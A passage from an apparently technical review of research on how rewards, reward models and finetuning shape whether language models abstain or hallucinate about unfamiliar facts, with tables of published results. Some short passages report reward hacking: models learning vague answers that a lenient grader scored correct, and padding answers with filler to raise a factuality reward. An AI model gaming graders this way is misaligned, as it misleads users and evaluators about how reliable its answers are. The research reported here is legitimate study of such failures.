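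Gao and colleagues change both the reward and the order of training. If at least one of the eight responses in a group is correct, the question counts as solvable, and wrong answers and abstentions both score −1. If none is correct, an abstention scores +1 and a wrong answer −1. The model's current responses thus determine which questions count as solvable, whereas other methods assign these labels before training.

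This reward alone does not remove the trap, because abstentions still have an advantage of +1.73 in the group with six wrong answers and two abstentions. A two-stage schedule deals with this. In the first half of training, a random half of the questions use a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so groups without a correct answer have no effect. The other questions use the new reward, so the model doesn't stop abstaining. In the second half, all questions use the new reward. The table shows the results on Natural Questions.

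| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 / 55.3 / 6.0 | 23.0 / 44.5 / 32.5 |
| Two values | 56.3 / 43.7 / 0.0 | 37.0 / 63.0 / 0.0 |
| Three values | 34.9 / 11.5 / 53.6 | 11.9 / 5.1 / 83.0 |
| Two stages | 42.7 / 16.7 / 40.6 | 26.3 / 24.2 / 49.5 |

Both stages matter. When Gao and colleagues used the new reward throughout, Llama got only 36% right. When they used only the plain reward in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining, and the second stage could not restore the behavior.

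The two-stage models answer more questions correctly than the untrained models and make far fewer errors. Whether they beat models trained with the three-valued reward depends on how heavily errors are penalized. If a wrong answer subtracts as much as a correct one adds, the two-stage method scores 26.0 for Llama against 23.4 for the three-valued reward, but for Qwen it scores 2.1 against 6.8. Gao and colleagues report a gain for both Llama and Qwen because they use a reliability score that gives zero to a model that always abstains as well as to one that is always wrong.

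The extra errors come from how the method defines a solvable question. It counts a question as solvable if the model gets it right at least once in eight attempts, and training then penalizes abstention. A question that the model gets right only 8% of the time has about an even chance of meeting this definition. The method therefore sets a low threshold for answering, much as SliCK does for counting a fact as known.

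Another of their experiments is relevant to the claim that unfamiliar examples set the default. They trained Llama only on questions that it answered correctly about 90% of the time. It then abstained on 0.5% of the test questions and got 51% wrong. When they trained it with the same reward on questions that it got right only about 10% of the time, it abstained on 39% and got 18% wrong. A model trained on few questions it can't answer has little chance to learn how to respond to them.

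*TIAR* leaves the rewards unchanged and adjusts only the advantage of abstentions, after the division. If a share *p* of the attempted answers in the group is correct, it adds 1 − 2*p*. This discourages abstention on questions the model usually gets right. In a group with no correct answer it adds 1, which strengthens the push towards abstention, so it does not remedy the trap. Its gains are small. On a measure that combines how many of its abstentions are justified with how many justified abstentions it makes, it beat the plain three-valued reward on 17 of 31 test sets, with one training run per method.

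The fix proposed in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* is to remove abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence between 0 and 1. Its reward is 1 minus the squared difference between that confidence and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong). A model that is right 70% of the time gets its highest average reward, 0.79, by reporting 0.7. The developer then hides answers below a chosen confidence, and can change that cut-off without retraining the model.

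The reward in *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) suits its own purpose but teaches the wrong default for unfamiliar facts. The paper studies questions that lack the information needed to solve them, where an abstention earns 0.3 and a correct explanation of what is missing adds 0.7. On questions that have an answer, a wrong answer scores 0 and an abstention −1. This penalty limits over-abstention. The model abstained on 20% of the answerable test questions with the penalty and 36% without it. But an obscure fact has an answer, so a model that does not know it scores better by guessing than by abstaining.

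### Graders that can be wrong

All of these rewards depend on a grader that can tell correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions apart. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that graded answers with a simple rule, Llama abstained on about 96% of the CRAG questions and got none right. Presumably the rule rejected correct answers that used different words, so most groups seemed to contain only wrong answers and abstentions.

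A lenient grader causes the opposite problem. Gao and colleagues found that when a language model alone graded responses as correct, wrong or abstaining, the trained model learned to give vague responses. The grader counted these as correct if they included the answer and as abstentions if they did not. The researchers therefore search for phrases such as "I don't know" first, and use the grader only for the remaining responses.

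Long answers are harder to grade because the grader has to check every claim. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) notes that one common checker can take several minutes per response, and RL needs scores for a great many responses. Developers often use a reward model instead, but that model has gaps in its own knowledge.

### What a reward model predicts when it does not know

If judging a response requires a fact that the reward model has not learned, the model guesses according to the mix of scores in its unfamiliar training examples.

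Kang and colleagues tested this with Llama 2 7B on the same multiple-choice and trivia datasets, training it to predict 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Half of the familiar examples had correct answers and half had wrong ones. The unfamiliar examples all had correct answers in one run and wrong answers in the other.

On familiar test questions, the models gave higher scores to correct answers than to wrong ones. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's scores moved towards 1 and the second's towards 0, whether the answers were correct or wrong. The labels on a reward model's unfamiliar training examples can thus determine whether it gives high or low scores to answers it can't judge.

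In factual writing, a reward model is safer if it scores low when unsure. Suppose a true claim in a biography is worth +2, a false one −3, and an omitted one 0, the values Kang and colleagues used. The writing model wrongly guesses that an obscure archer was born in Stockholm. If the reward model scores the guess +2, RL makes the writing model more likely to invent such details, each of which should score −3. If the reward model instead scores a true claim −3, RL trains the writing model to leave out a claim that is worth +2. Scoring true claims too low leads to shorter answers that cover less, while the error of scoring false claims too high tends to grow, because RL keeps moving the writing model towards whatever scores well.

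### Training the reward model on its own base model's text

Reward models often learn from text that another model wrote. Kang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B as their standard reward model on responses by GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 has learned many facts that Llama has not, so many of the claims that Llama can't judge have high scores in the training data. Llama therefore learns to treat unfamiliar claims as probably true.

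They built the alternative, which they call a conservative reward model, in four steps.

1. Finetune the base model to do the task, such as writing biographies.
2. Sample responses from it.
3. Label each response with an automatic fact-checker, at +2 for every true claim and −3 for every false one.
4. Train a reward model on these examples, starting from the same base model.

The writing model and the reward model have the same gaps in their knowledge. When the reward model cannot judge a claim, the writing model was probably guessing, and most guesses about obscure people are false. The unfamiliar examples therefore have mostly low scores without anyone having to select them, so there is no need to test which facts the base model knows. The fact-checker also labels far fewer responses than it would if it supplied every score during RL.

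The standard reward model greatly overestimated the scores of new responses that were unfamiliar, while the conservative reward model did not. Kang and colleagues then used each reward model to train a writing model with RL, starting from the same SFT model. The table gives the average fraction of claims that were true.

| Training | Biographies | Plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.47 | 0.45 |
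| RL with the standard reward model | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| RL with the conservative reward model | 0.64 | 0.80 |

For plot summaries, this means about one false claim for every four true ones, compared with more than one for every true one after SFT. At every level of familiarity, the model trained with the conservative reward model made about as many true claims as the SFT model, or more, and fewer false ones. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, the SFT model described a small yellow dog who lives with a boy called Jimmy. The other model wrote only that it is a series of short films featuring puppets, which is nearly right.

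The comparison is confounded because the two reward models learned from text by different writers, and only the conservative one trained on the kind of writing it scored during RL, which was Llama's. Some of the gain may come from that rather than from the low scores on unfamiliar claims. A cleaner test would train both on Llama's own responses and change only the scores of the unfamiliar ones, as in the short-answer experiment. The same fact-checker also labelled the training data and measured the final result, so any systematic mistakes it makes would count in the method's favour.

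### Later work on long answers

These results come from a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters, and no one seems to have repeated the comparison on a recent model. The most similar work is *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which also ties the reward to what the base model knows. It collects claims that the base model expresses reliably and checks them before training. During RL, a checklist of these facts and a reward model for truthfulness provide the scores, without any searches.

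*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reran several published factuality methods and found filler (true but irrelevant claims) in about two fifths of the long answers from every method that produces them. One method's reward rose with the amount of filler, so a model could raise its score by padding. The reward in FLAME, the method of Lin and colleagues, scored the base model's text higher than the trained model's.

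A reward of +2 for each true claim encourages the same padding, since a safe, trivial fact earns as much as a useful one. A conservative reward model would not prevent this, because its uncertainty about trivial facts is low. To address the problem, *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) lists the information that a full answer to each question should contain and rewards the language model for covering it.

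## Interference with stored facts as a rival explanation

Abstention targets, special tokens and rewards for admitting ignorance all rest on the idea that a model learns how to respond from unfamiliar examples. A rival explanation is that finetuning adjusts the same parameters that store the model's facts, so learning a new fact can damage an old one, and the model then gives wrong answers to questions it used to get right. If most hallucinations after finetuning arise this way, the choice of targets matters less than whether the model learns new facts at all.

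### Harm that arrives with the new facts

Gekhman and colleagues (2024) finetuned PaLM 2-S on sets of 6,142 questions, varying only the share that SliCK had labelled Unknown. They trained for 50 passes through the data, long enough for the model to learn every training answer. The test questions were about other people and places, so the model could answer them only from what it had learned in pretraining.

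The model learned Unknown examples far more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy peaked after five to ten passes, when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the Unknown ones. When training stopped at that point, removing the Unknown examples from the training data made almost no difference. With longer training, accuracy fell as the model learned the Unknown examples. A model finetuned only on Unknown examples answered 95.6% of the HighlyKnown test questions correctly at its best stopping point, but only 55.8% after 50 passes.

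A straight line describes the relation well. Let K be the share of the training set that consists of known examples the model has learned, and U the same share for Unknown examples. Then, in percentage points,

accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 K − 8.3 U.

When half of the finetuning set was Unknown, learning that half lowered accuracy by about 4 points. Accuracy also fell on seven kinds of question that never appeared in finetuning, though by less (up to 6 points, compared with up to 14). For example, learning where places are located made the model worse at saying who founded something. Gekhman and colleagues took this spread as a sign that the model had learned to produce answers without any basis in its knowledge.

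They also took a set in which half the questions were Unknown and replaced the answers to those questions with "I don't know". The table converts their results into outcomes per 100 test questions.

| Targets for the Unknown half | Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | Stopped early | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| True answers | 50 passes | 38.8 | 61.2 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | Stopped early | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |
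| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 34.4 | 21.2 | 44.4 |

When the relabelled model answered, it was right 61.8% of the time at both stopping points, so relabelling seemed to prevent long training from making its answers less accurate. But longer training still reduced its number of correct answers by 1.9 per 100 questions, compared with 4.2 for the other model. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the new targets from the effect of removing the new facts.

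### New facts with familiar-looking names

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Guy Kaplan, Gekhman and six others argue that fine-tuning causes hallucinations mainly by interfering with stored facts. They fine-tuned open models on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown questions, and tested them on other HighlyKnown questions. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B rose to 93% while it learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. Without the Unknown examples, it stayed at about 96%. Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, lost 11 to 12 points on these questions and 18 to 19 points on MaybeKnown questions, which they had answered correctly only some of the time.

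To find out what causes the loss of accuracy, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some had names made from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned all the new facts in both cases. With a million name-like places, accuracy on known questions dropped by 39 points. With identifiers, it dropped by 0 to 4 points, however many facts the model learned. Replacing the countries with invented names or random codes changed the drop by at most 3 points.

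They then varied the degree of resemblance by replacing one or two pieces of each invented name with pieces of identifiers. Before any finetuning, they measured how similar the base model's internal representations of these names were to those of real cities. The drops are for 10,000 new facts.

| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Drop in accuracy on known questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
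| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Fully name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

### Bergadena and Milan

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern by treating the model's memory as a store that it searches by similarity. The model turns each place name into a list of numbers, called a key, and links that key to an answer. Similar names have similar keys. When training links Bergadena to Greece, it also raises the score of "Greece" for every other key, in proportion to how much that key overlaps with Bergadena's. Milan's key overlaps a lot, so the score of "Greece" for Milan moves closer to that of "Italy". One new fact rarely changes the answer, but thousands of them may raise some wrong country's score above Italy's. Linking Loc_fcfb46ee to Greece makes an equally large update, but its key overlaps little with Milan's, so it has less effect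 on the answer for Milan.

Since the new places have random countries, many of these pushes cancel out. The typical disturbance to a stored fact grows with

√(M × ρ²),

where M is the number of new facts and ρ² is the average squared overlap between their keys and the stored one. A hundred times as many facts therefore disturb it ten times as much. The model forgets the fact if the disturbance exceeds the right answer's lead over its closest competitor, which would explain why facts it only partly knew suffered more.

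The formula does not work as a quantitative prediction. If the similarities in the table are taken as the overlap, M × ρ² is at least 200,000 for a million identifiers and at most 10,000 for 10,000 name-like places. The identifiers should therefore have done more damage, but the loss was at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the places. Kaplan and colleagues call the account qualitative and use it only to predict which condition does more harm, but here that prediction is also wrong. Perhaps a similarity of 0.45 is close to the minimum for any two strings in this model, in which case the real overlap is much smaller than 0.45.

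### Protecting the stored facts

If learning the new facts causes the damage, preventing that learning should prevent the damage. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Kaplan and colleagues froze the feed-forward layers, which are thought to hold most of the facts, and trained only the attention layers, which move information between tokens. The model learned the question format but only 1% of the new facts, and kept 93% accuracy on the known questions. In the two larger models, freezing the feed-forward layers was not enough, and they had to restrict training to a single component of the attention layers.

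Self-distillation also lets the model learn the new facts. The method freezes a copy of the model after one pass through the known examples, then trains on all the data with a penalty for moving away from the copy's predictions. Accuracy on known questions ended about 2 points below its peak instead of 15, and the model still learned 93% of the new facts, compared with 95% in ordinary SFT. LoRA and penalties on changes to the parameters helped much less.

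The benefit carried over to training on 15,000 ordinary instruction examples. Accuracy on known facts fell 7.4 points from its peak with standard SFT, 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training. These figures come from only 229 questions. Standard SFT also ended just 2.6 points below the base model, so most of its drop reversed a gain made earlier in training.

It is unclear whether the model loses these facts or only its access to them. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, argue that drops in performance often reflect a change in how a model approaches a task rather than lost knowledge. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) points out that accuracy at a single point in training can't distinguish lost knowledge from lost access, since a different prompt or brief training on a few old examples can restore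 seemingly lost abilities. Kaplan and colleagues accept that interference may damage recall without erasing the knowledge.

### The case against a habit of answering

Kaplan and colleagues use the experiments with invented places to argue against the explanation that Schulman and Goldberg popularised, in which finetuning teaches a model the habit of answering without knowledge. Their argument has four steps.

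1. SFT rewards an answer on every example, whether or not the model has any basis for it. If the harm came from a habit learned this way, new facts should do about the same harm whatever the names look like.
2. The runs with name-like places and with identifiers used the same question, the same kinds of answer and the same number of examples, and the model learned all the facts in both.
3. The harm differed greatly between them, and it followed a resemblance that was there before finetuning.
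4. A habit of answering is therefore not the main cause.

They describe the results as hard to reconcile with a purely behavioral account, but acknowledge that several causes can operate together. Step 1 is weakly supported, while steps 2 and 3 are well supported, although the experiment used only one kind of question and a small model.

By the frequency argument, a model can learn a separate default for any group of examples it can tell apart from the rest. A code such as Loc_fcfb46ee looks nothing like a city name, so what the model learns to do with codes need not carry over to cities. A more serious problem is that the question about Milan is familiar. A model that guesses only where recall fails would still answer "Italy", so the default-answer claim predicts no harm to the Milan answer in either run. The experiment does count against a broader idea, close to the one Gekhman and colleagues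 suggested in 2024, that finetuning on unfamiliar facts makes a model answer carelessly even when it knows the answer.

### Questions the model could never answer

Kaplan and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination only if the model answered the question correctly before finetuning. They separate these errors from those that come from gaps in pretraining, which are the errors the default-answer claim is about.

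In the 2024 experiment, the training targets had a larger effect than interference. About a third of the test questions were Unknown, and interference can't do much harm there because the model has almost no correct answers to lose. In the half-Unknown set, long training reduced correct answers by about 4 per 100. Relabelling cut wrong answers from 57 to 22, but also lost about 7 correct ones. Interference explains the loss from long training, while the targets explain most of the drop in wrong answers.

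Self-distillation would be a good way to separate the two accounts. A model that learns new facts this way should still answer that Milan is in Italy. But the frozen copy it imitates guesses about obscure villages, so if the default-answer claim is right, the finetuned model should keep guessing about them. Kaplan and colleagues did not test this prediction, because they used only questions that the base model could answer at least some of the time.

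The accounts do offer competing explanations for one result, the preference for B and C that Kang and colleagues produced in Llama 2, because interference might produce it too. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained models on single odd texts, including one that associates joy with the color vermilion. After training on that text, a model also described polluted water and human skin as vermilion. The effect was strongest when the model had given the word a probability below one in a thousand before training, and it was much weaker for questions about other themes, such as countries or jobs.

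Training on B and C could likewise make those letters slightly more probable on every question, but change the answer only where the model has no strong candidate. The TriviaQA control is evidence against this explanation. If training had simply made "I don't know" more probable everywhere, a model trained with the phrase placed at random should have used it most on unfamiliar questions, where competing answers are weakest. Instead, the model used it equally often at every level of familiarity.

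Finetuning can also change how a model responds while leaving the relevant information in place. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) finetuned a Llama 3.1 assistant on trivia-style questions, after which it declined far fewer questions with false premises. A simple classifier could still separate answerable from unanswerable questions using the model's internal states, even when trained on the model before finetuning. About 60 training steps on abstention examples restored much of the lost behavior. Those steps may have taught the behavior anew, but the classifier result is hard to explain if finetuning had destroyed the information that separates the two kinds of question. The evidence is indirect, though, because questions with false premises differ from questions about unfamiliar facts.

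*InstructReplay* (Shi, Kou and Zhou, 2026) found a similar split in newer assistants. After three small models were finetuned on 9,600 questions and answers about new facts, their scores on tests that require a written answer fell by 35 points on average, while MMLU, scored from the probabilities of the answer options, fell by 0.4. The median response to an IFEval prompt shrank from 190 words to 20, in line with the short training answers. Distillation on the new answers, which resembles Kaplan's method, lowered IFEval accuracy by 43 points, compared with 45 for ordinary SFT. Matching the original model's predictions on that model's own answers to general instructions reduced the loss to about 3 points. Self-distillation on factual questions may therefore protect a model's facts but not its habits, which for a commercial assistant include abstention.

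### When confident errors begin

Zucchet and colleagues found that their small model made confident errors about unseen people during pretraining, as soon as it started to learn about individuals. Finetuning therefore cannot explain these errors, whether by teaching the model a habit of guessing on unfamiliar examples or by damaging stored facts with new ones. One possible explanation is that the model searches its memory by similarity, so an unseen name retrieves some details of people with similar names. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that storing more people in a memory of the same size would make this worse, but they did not test it.

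Finetuning the model on new people made its knowledge of the old ones collapse within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing old biographies into the data only partly prevented this. The attention patterns barely changed, and a tiny network with no attention layers behaved the same way, so the damage was probably in the feed-forward layers. Finetuning on people who had appeared rarely in pretraining caused no such collapse and raised accuracy on them from about 50% to nearly 70%.

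Unlike the small model, PaLM 2-S in the 2024 experiment lost little until it had learned the new facts. Early stopping would not have helped the small model. The difference may arise because every biography in the small model's training had the same six attributes, so each new person probably overlapped heavily with all the old ones.

### Filtering, early stopping and relabelling

The two accounts often recommend the same measure for different reasons, and they disagree about what it leaves unsolved.

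| Measure | If new facts damage old ones | If unfamiliar targets set the default |
|---|---|---|
| Filter out unfamiliar examples | Protects known facts | Leaves the default to the rest of the data |
| Stop training early | Protects known facts if the model has learned few new ones | Leaves the habit of guessing in place |
| Relabel as "I don't know" | Protects known facts, but may spread abstention to similar names | Teaches abstention on new unfamiliar questions |
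| Self-distillation on the original answers | Protects known facts | Changes little |

Filtering works best when it removes only answers the model cannot produce. Kaplan and colleagues found that training on HighlyKnown examples alone cut accuracy on WeaklyKnown questions from about 16% to 4–5%. In the 2024 study, a model finetuned on MaybeKnown examples reached 43.6% accuracy on the whole test set, compared with 40.5% for one finetuned on HighlyKnown examples.

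The accounts differ most on early stopping. It avoids interference in large models, but networks tend to learn a blind guess before they memorise individual answers, so a model stopped early may already guess by default. PaLM 2-S answered every question at its best stopping point and got 57% wrong. Gekhman and colleagues warn that a single stopping point may not suit a model that learns many tasks at once.

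Relabelling removes the new fact, so both accounts predict fewer errors. But the similarity-based memory also suggests a drawback. Linking thousands of unfamiliar names to "I don't know" would push similar names towards the same response, and these pushes would add up because they all point the same way. The model might then abstain when asked about Milan. The size of this effect is uncertain, because the pushes weaken once the model has learned the phrase, and Kaplan and colleagues did not test abstention as a target. Relabelling made PaLM 2-S lose 7 correct answers, which fits this prediction, but wrong familiarity labels could also explain the loss.

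A developer who accepts both accounts could relabel the unfamiliar examples and apply self-distillation only to the familiar ones. Self-distillation on the unfamiliar examples would work against their new targets, because the frozen copy still guesses on those.

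## Where the chosen default fails to appear

A model trained to abstain on unfamiliar examples learns to abstain on questions that resemble them, as measured by whatever internal signals finetuning was able to use. This default can fail to appear when users ask about names that are only partly familiar to the model, word their requests in ways the developer did not foresee, or ask questions that nobody could answer. It can also disappear after further training.

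### Recognised names and missing facts

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found an abstention default in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They traced how features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, lead the model to its next token. One group of features represents "can't answer", is active by default when a user asks a question, and pushes the model to decline. Features that respond to well-known names suppress this group, and the model then answers. It answers that Michael Jordan plays basketball, but declines to name the sport of Michael Batkin, about whom it has no information. When the researchers artificially activated the known-name features for Batkin, the model answered that he plays chess.

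This mechanism fails when the model recognises a name but knows little about the person. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Recognising his name was enough to suppress "can't answer", although the question required knowing his publications. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* gives a cruder example from a small Google model, which confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when prompted in Arabic.

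The frequency argument suggests that training on unfamiliar examples could produce the same error. If the model's clearest signal is whether it recognises the name, a question about an obscure fact about a famous person is grouped with other questions about recognised names, where most training targets are true answers. The best single prediction for that group is an answer, even if a few of its targets are "I don't know".

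*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) measured how far recognition and reliability can diverge in four versions of Bielik, a family of Polish language models, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. It asked them about athletes, cities, writers and musicians, using 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names of each kind. A statistic measuring how concentrated a model's internal activity was before it wrote anything separated famous from invented names almost perfectly, scoring 0.95 to 1.00, where 0.5 is chance. It separated famous names from obscure real ones equally well, so the models were not merely reacting to odd strings of letters. The signal was this strong even in the smallest model.

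Accuracy depended much more on model size. Brzezinka sampled five one-sentence answers about each of 42 famous athletes and had a stronger model grade them. From the smallest model to the largest, all five answers were right for 0, 2, 10 and 19 athletes. This standard was harsh because it also failed some answers that the length limit had cut off. A more lenient standard, which checked the key facts, gave 6, 16, 24 and 33. Small models often identified the athlete correctly but added an invented honour, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won.

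No method reliably separated right from wrong answers about famous athletes. A linear probe scored 0.93 on the largest model, but Brzezinka treats this result as only suggestive because the other results were inconsistent. Semantic entropy reached 0.87 on this task, but it was worse than the concentration statistic at spotting invented names.

The familiarity signal hardly ever led the models to abstain. Of 2,520 answers about athletes, 840 concerned invented people, but the models declined only twice and hedged once. The prompt asked for a one-sentence answer, which may have discouraged abstention, and Brzezinka did no abstention training. Still, even small models seem to have a familiarity signal that finetuning could use. A default tied to that signal would catch invented athletes but miss invented honours for real ones. Phi-4's training questions about made-up people such as Edgar Greenwood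 have the same limitation, because they teach the model to abstain on unfamiliar names.

### Prompts without the instruction

Even probes for familiarity can depend on how a question begins. Brzezinka trained probes on questions starting with "Who is", and they worked less well on questions about cities, which started with "What is". When both sets of questions used the same neutral wording, the probes' scores on cities rose to 0.999 or higher.

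Trained abstention can depend even more on wording. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, used RL to make two small models more cautious. In Qwen3-4B, abstention on unanswerable mathematics problems rose from 5.5% to 78%. On SimpleQA, wrong answers fell from 71% to 5%, and correct ones from 2.7% to 0.7%.

In a separate experiment, half of the training prompts included an instruction to respond "I don't know" to unanswerable questions, and the other half did not. When tested without the instruction, the model did not abstain on any of the unanswerable questions.

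The meaning of this result depends on how training scored abstention on the prompts without the instruction, which Wang and colleagues do not report. Their general reward for short answers gives 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, so abstaining maximizes a model's expected reward when its chance of being right is below 10%.

If this reward applied to both halves, abstaining on an unanswerable problem always earned more than attempting an answer. The model still did not learn to abstain without the instruction. The likely reason, following Goldberg's 2023 point, is that the model may never have abstained without the instruction, so there were no abstentions to reward.

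If the prompts without the instruction gave no credit for abstaining, the model was rewarded for abstaining only when told to, and learned to do so. It could distinguish the two halves of the prompts perfectly because the instruction is visible. The experiment would then show nothing about whether abstention can generalise.

A clearer test would use the same reward for both halves and start, as Kang and colleagues did, from a model that already sometimes abstains without being asked. The experiment does show that adding prompts without the instruction does not by itself produce a default. Wang and colleagues recommend putting the instruction in the system prompt, the text a developer places before every conversation. That works for a company that runs its own assistant, but anyone who downloads the model can leave the instruction out.

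A model can abstain without a reminder in the prompt. Becker and colleagues' Recall Rewrite model abstained on about half of the biographies, although the test prompts didn't mention abstaining. Its training prompts were ordinary user requests, so its abstention did not become tied to a standard instruction.

### Questions that have no answer for other reasons

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, sorted questions that call for abstention into six kinds:

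- the answer is unknown to everyone;
- the question rests on a false premise;
- the answer may have changed since the model's training;
- the answer depends on personal opinion;
- the question leaves out a necessary fact;
- the user's intention is unclear.

A question may leave out a fact needed to answer it. For example, a user may ask how much of a drug to give a dog, when the prescription is in milligrams per kilogram, without mentioning the dog's weight. The model may know everything else it needs to answer, so there is no reason to expect an abstention default that depends on the model's missing knowledge to appear.

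One study tested 20 models on 20 datasets. Abstention ranged from nearly perfect on a set of plainly unanswerable questions to nearly zero on a set of medical ones. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well. On questions whose answers had changed since training, models that gave more correct answers tended to abstain less. A small language model judged whether each response was an abstention and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

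Finetuning on familiar claims helps with some kinds of unanswerable question more than others. The table compares Becker and colleagues' Recall Rewrite and standard models on the three parts of UnknownBench. The rates for answerable questions are calculated from the published precision.

| Why there is no answer | Unanswerable questions declined: standard | Unanswerable questions declined: Recall Rewrite | Answerable questions declined: standard | Answerable questions declined: Recall Rewrite |
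|---|---|---|---|---|
| False premise | 57% | 64% | 12% | 23% |
| Invented concept | 44% | 66% | 12% | 27% |
| Real noun replaced by an invented one | 51% | 79% | 24% | 47% |

Abstention rose by 22 to 28 points on questions with invented words, but by only about 8 points on questions with false premises. In the false-premise set, abstention on answerable questions rose by 11 points, so the model became slightly worse at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Invented words produce much the same signal as unfamiliar names, but a false premise can consist entirely of familiar words.

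A model can also recognise that a question has no answer and answer it anyway. *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) studies mathematics and code prompts that break a formal rule. For example, the cotangent of −540° is undefined, but models sometimes give it as 0. In 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, Du and Hu removed the variation that answerable prompts have in common, then took the difference between the average internal state on impossible prompts and the average on matching answerable ones. How closely a new prompt's state pointed in the direction of that difference separated impossible from answerable prompts with an average score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance.

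Du and Hu then found the direction for safety refusal by comparing harmful with harmless requests. Its cosine with the impossibility direction averaged only 0.09, where 1 means two directions are the same and 0 means they are unrelated. The models' signal for impossible questions was thus nearly separate from the one behind their refusals of harmful requests. When Du and Hu pushed the internal states along the impossibility direction, the models' responses changed, and in the strongest cases the effect was 33 to 52 points larger than with a random direction. The signal can therefore influence the answer, but normally has too little effect on it.

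In six comparisons of base models with their finetuned versions, the gap was about the same before and after finetuning, so ordinary finetuning neither created nor closed it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar failure in reasoning models, which do not abstain even though their internal states reflect whether a problem is solvable. Du and Hu limit their claims to formal impossibility, and they used language models to help label their steering results.

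The knowledge-weighted model of Lee and colleagues, which flags doubtful answers with a special token, provides some evidence to the contrary. They tested it on three datasets it had never trained on. On the answerable questions in two of them, SelfAware and RefuNQ, it flagged 17% and 20% of its correct answers and, by calculation, about 54% of its wrong ones. On HaluEval, one of its training datasets, it flagged 11% of its correct answers and 56% of its wrong ones. The behavior therefore carried over well to new questions about facts.

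The model's flagging carried over less well to questions without an answer. In RefuNQ and the third set, NEC, the unanswerable questions contain invented concepts. The model flagged about 67% of these, compared with 47% of the answerable questions in RefuNQ and 50% in NEC. In SelfAware, where most of the unanswerable questions have no agreed answer, it flagged only 16% of them, compared with 42% of the answerable ones. This fits what the model learned. It was right on only about 31% of the answerable questions, so many of them asked for facts it didn't have. But a question such as whether free will exists is not about a missing fact, and the model had no examples that taught it to flag such questions.

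### What later training does

Later training can weaken abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues found that two models finetuned for reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the versions they started from. The reasoning models often invented the missing information, and some gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. Longer reasoning made their answers more accurate but generally reduced abstention further. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the size of the effect may differ today.

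They also tested Tülu 3, an open model that AI2 saved after each stage of finetuning. Finetuning as a whole increased abstention on most kinds of unanswerable question, though not on those with missing context. The last stage, RL with rewards for verifiably correct answers, reduced abstention. That fits the TruthRL result, in which Llama almost stopped abstaining when trained with a two-valued reward.

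OLMo 3, a later AI2 model, changed in the opposite direction. Becker and colleagues asked the 7-billion-parameter version for the same 500 biographies after each stage.

| Stage | Abstentions | Supported claims | False claims | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 9 | 4,638 | 10,500 | 30.7% |
| Preference tuning | 200 | 5,230 | 6,200 | 45.7% |
| RL | 229 | 4,860 | 4,500 | 51.8% |

After preference tuning, the model abstained on 191 more people and made about 600 more supported claims. It had almost never abstained on obscure people after SFT alone, so the habit came from the later stages. Those stages differed in both data and method, and Becker and colleagues did not isolate what caused the increase. They also did not test whether abstention learned through Recall Rewrite would survive such stages.

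*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* comes closer to that test. Its three assistants received abstention training with CRaFT and then safety training. The table shows the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions on Natural Questions.

| After | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 27 / 42 / 31 | 13 / 52 / 35 | 26 / 34 / 40 |
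| Abstention training | 18 / 21 / 63 | 16 / 30 / 54 | 20 / 24 / 55 |
| Abstention, then safety training | 24 / 35 / 41 | 16 / 29 / 54 | 25 / 15 / 59 |

Safety training undid about two thirds of the increase in Llama's abstention. It left Qwen's abstention unchanged and slightly raised Gemma's, while Gemma's wrong answers fell further. The published Llama figures after abstention training add up to 102 rather than 100.

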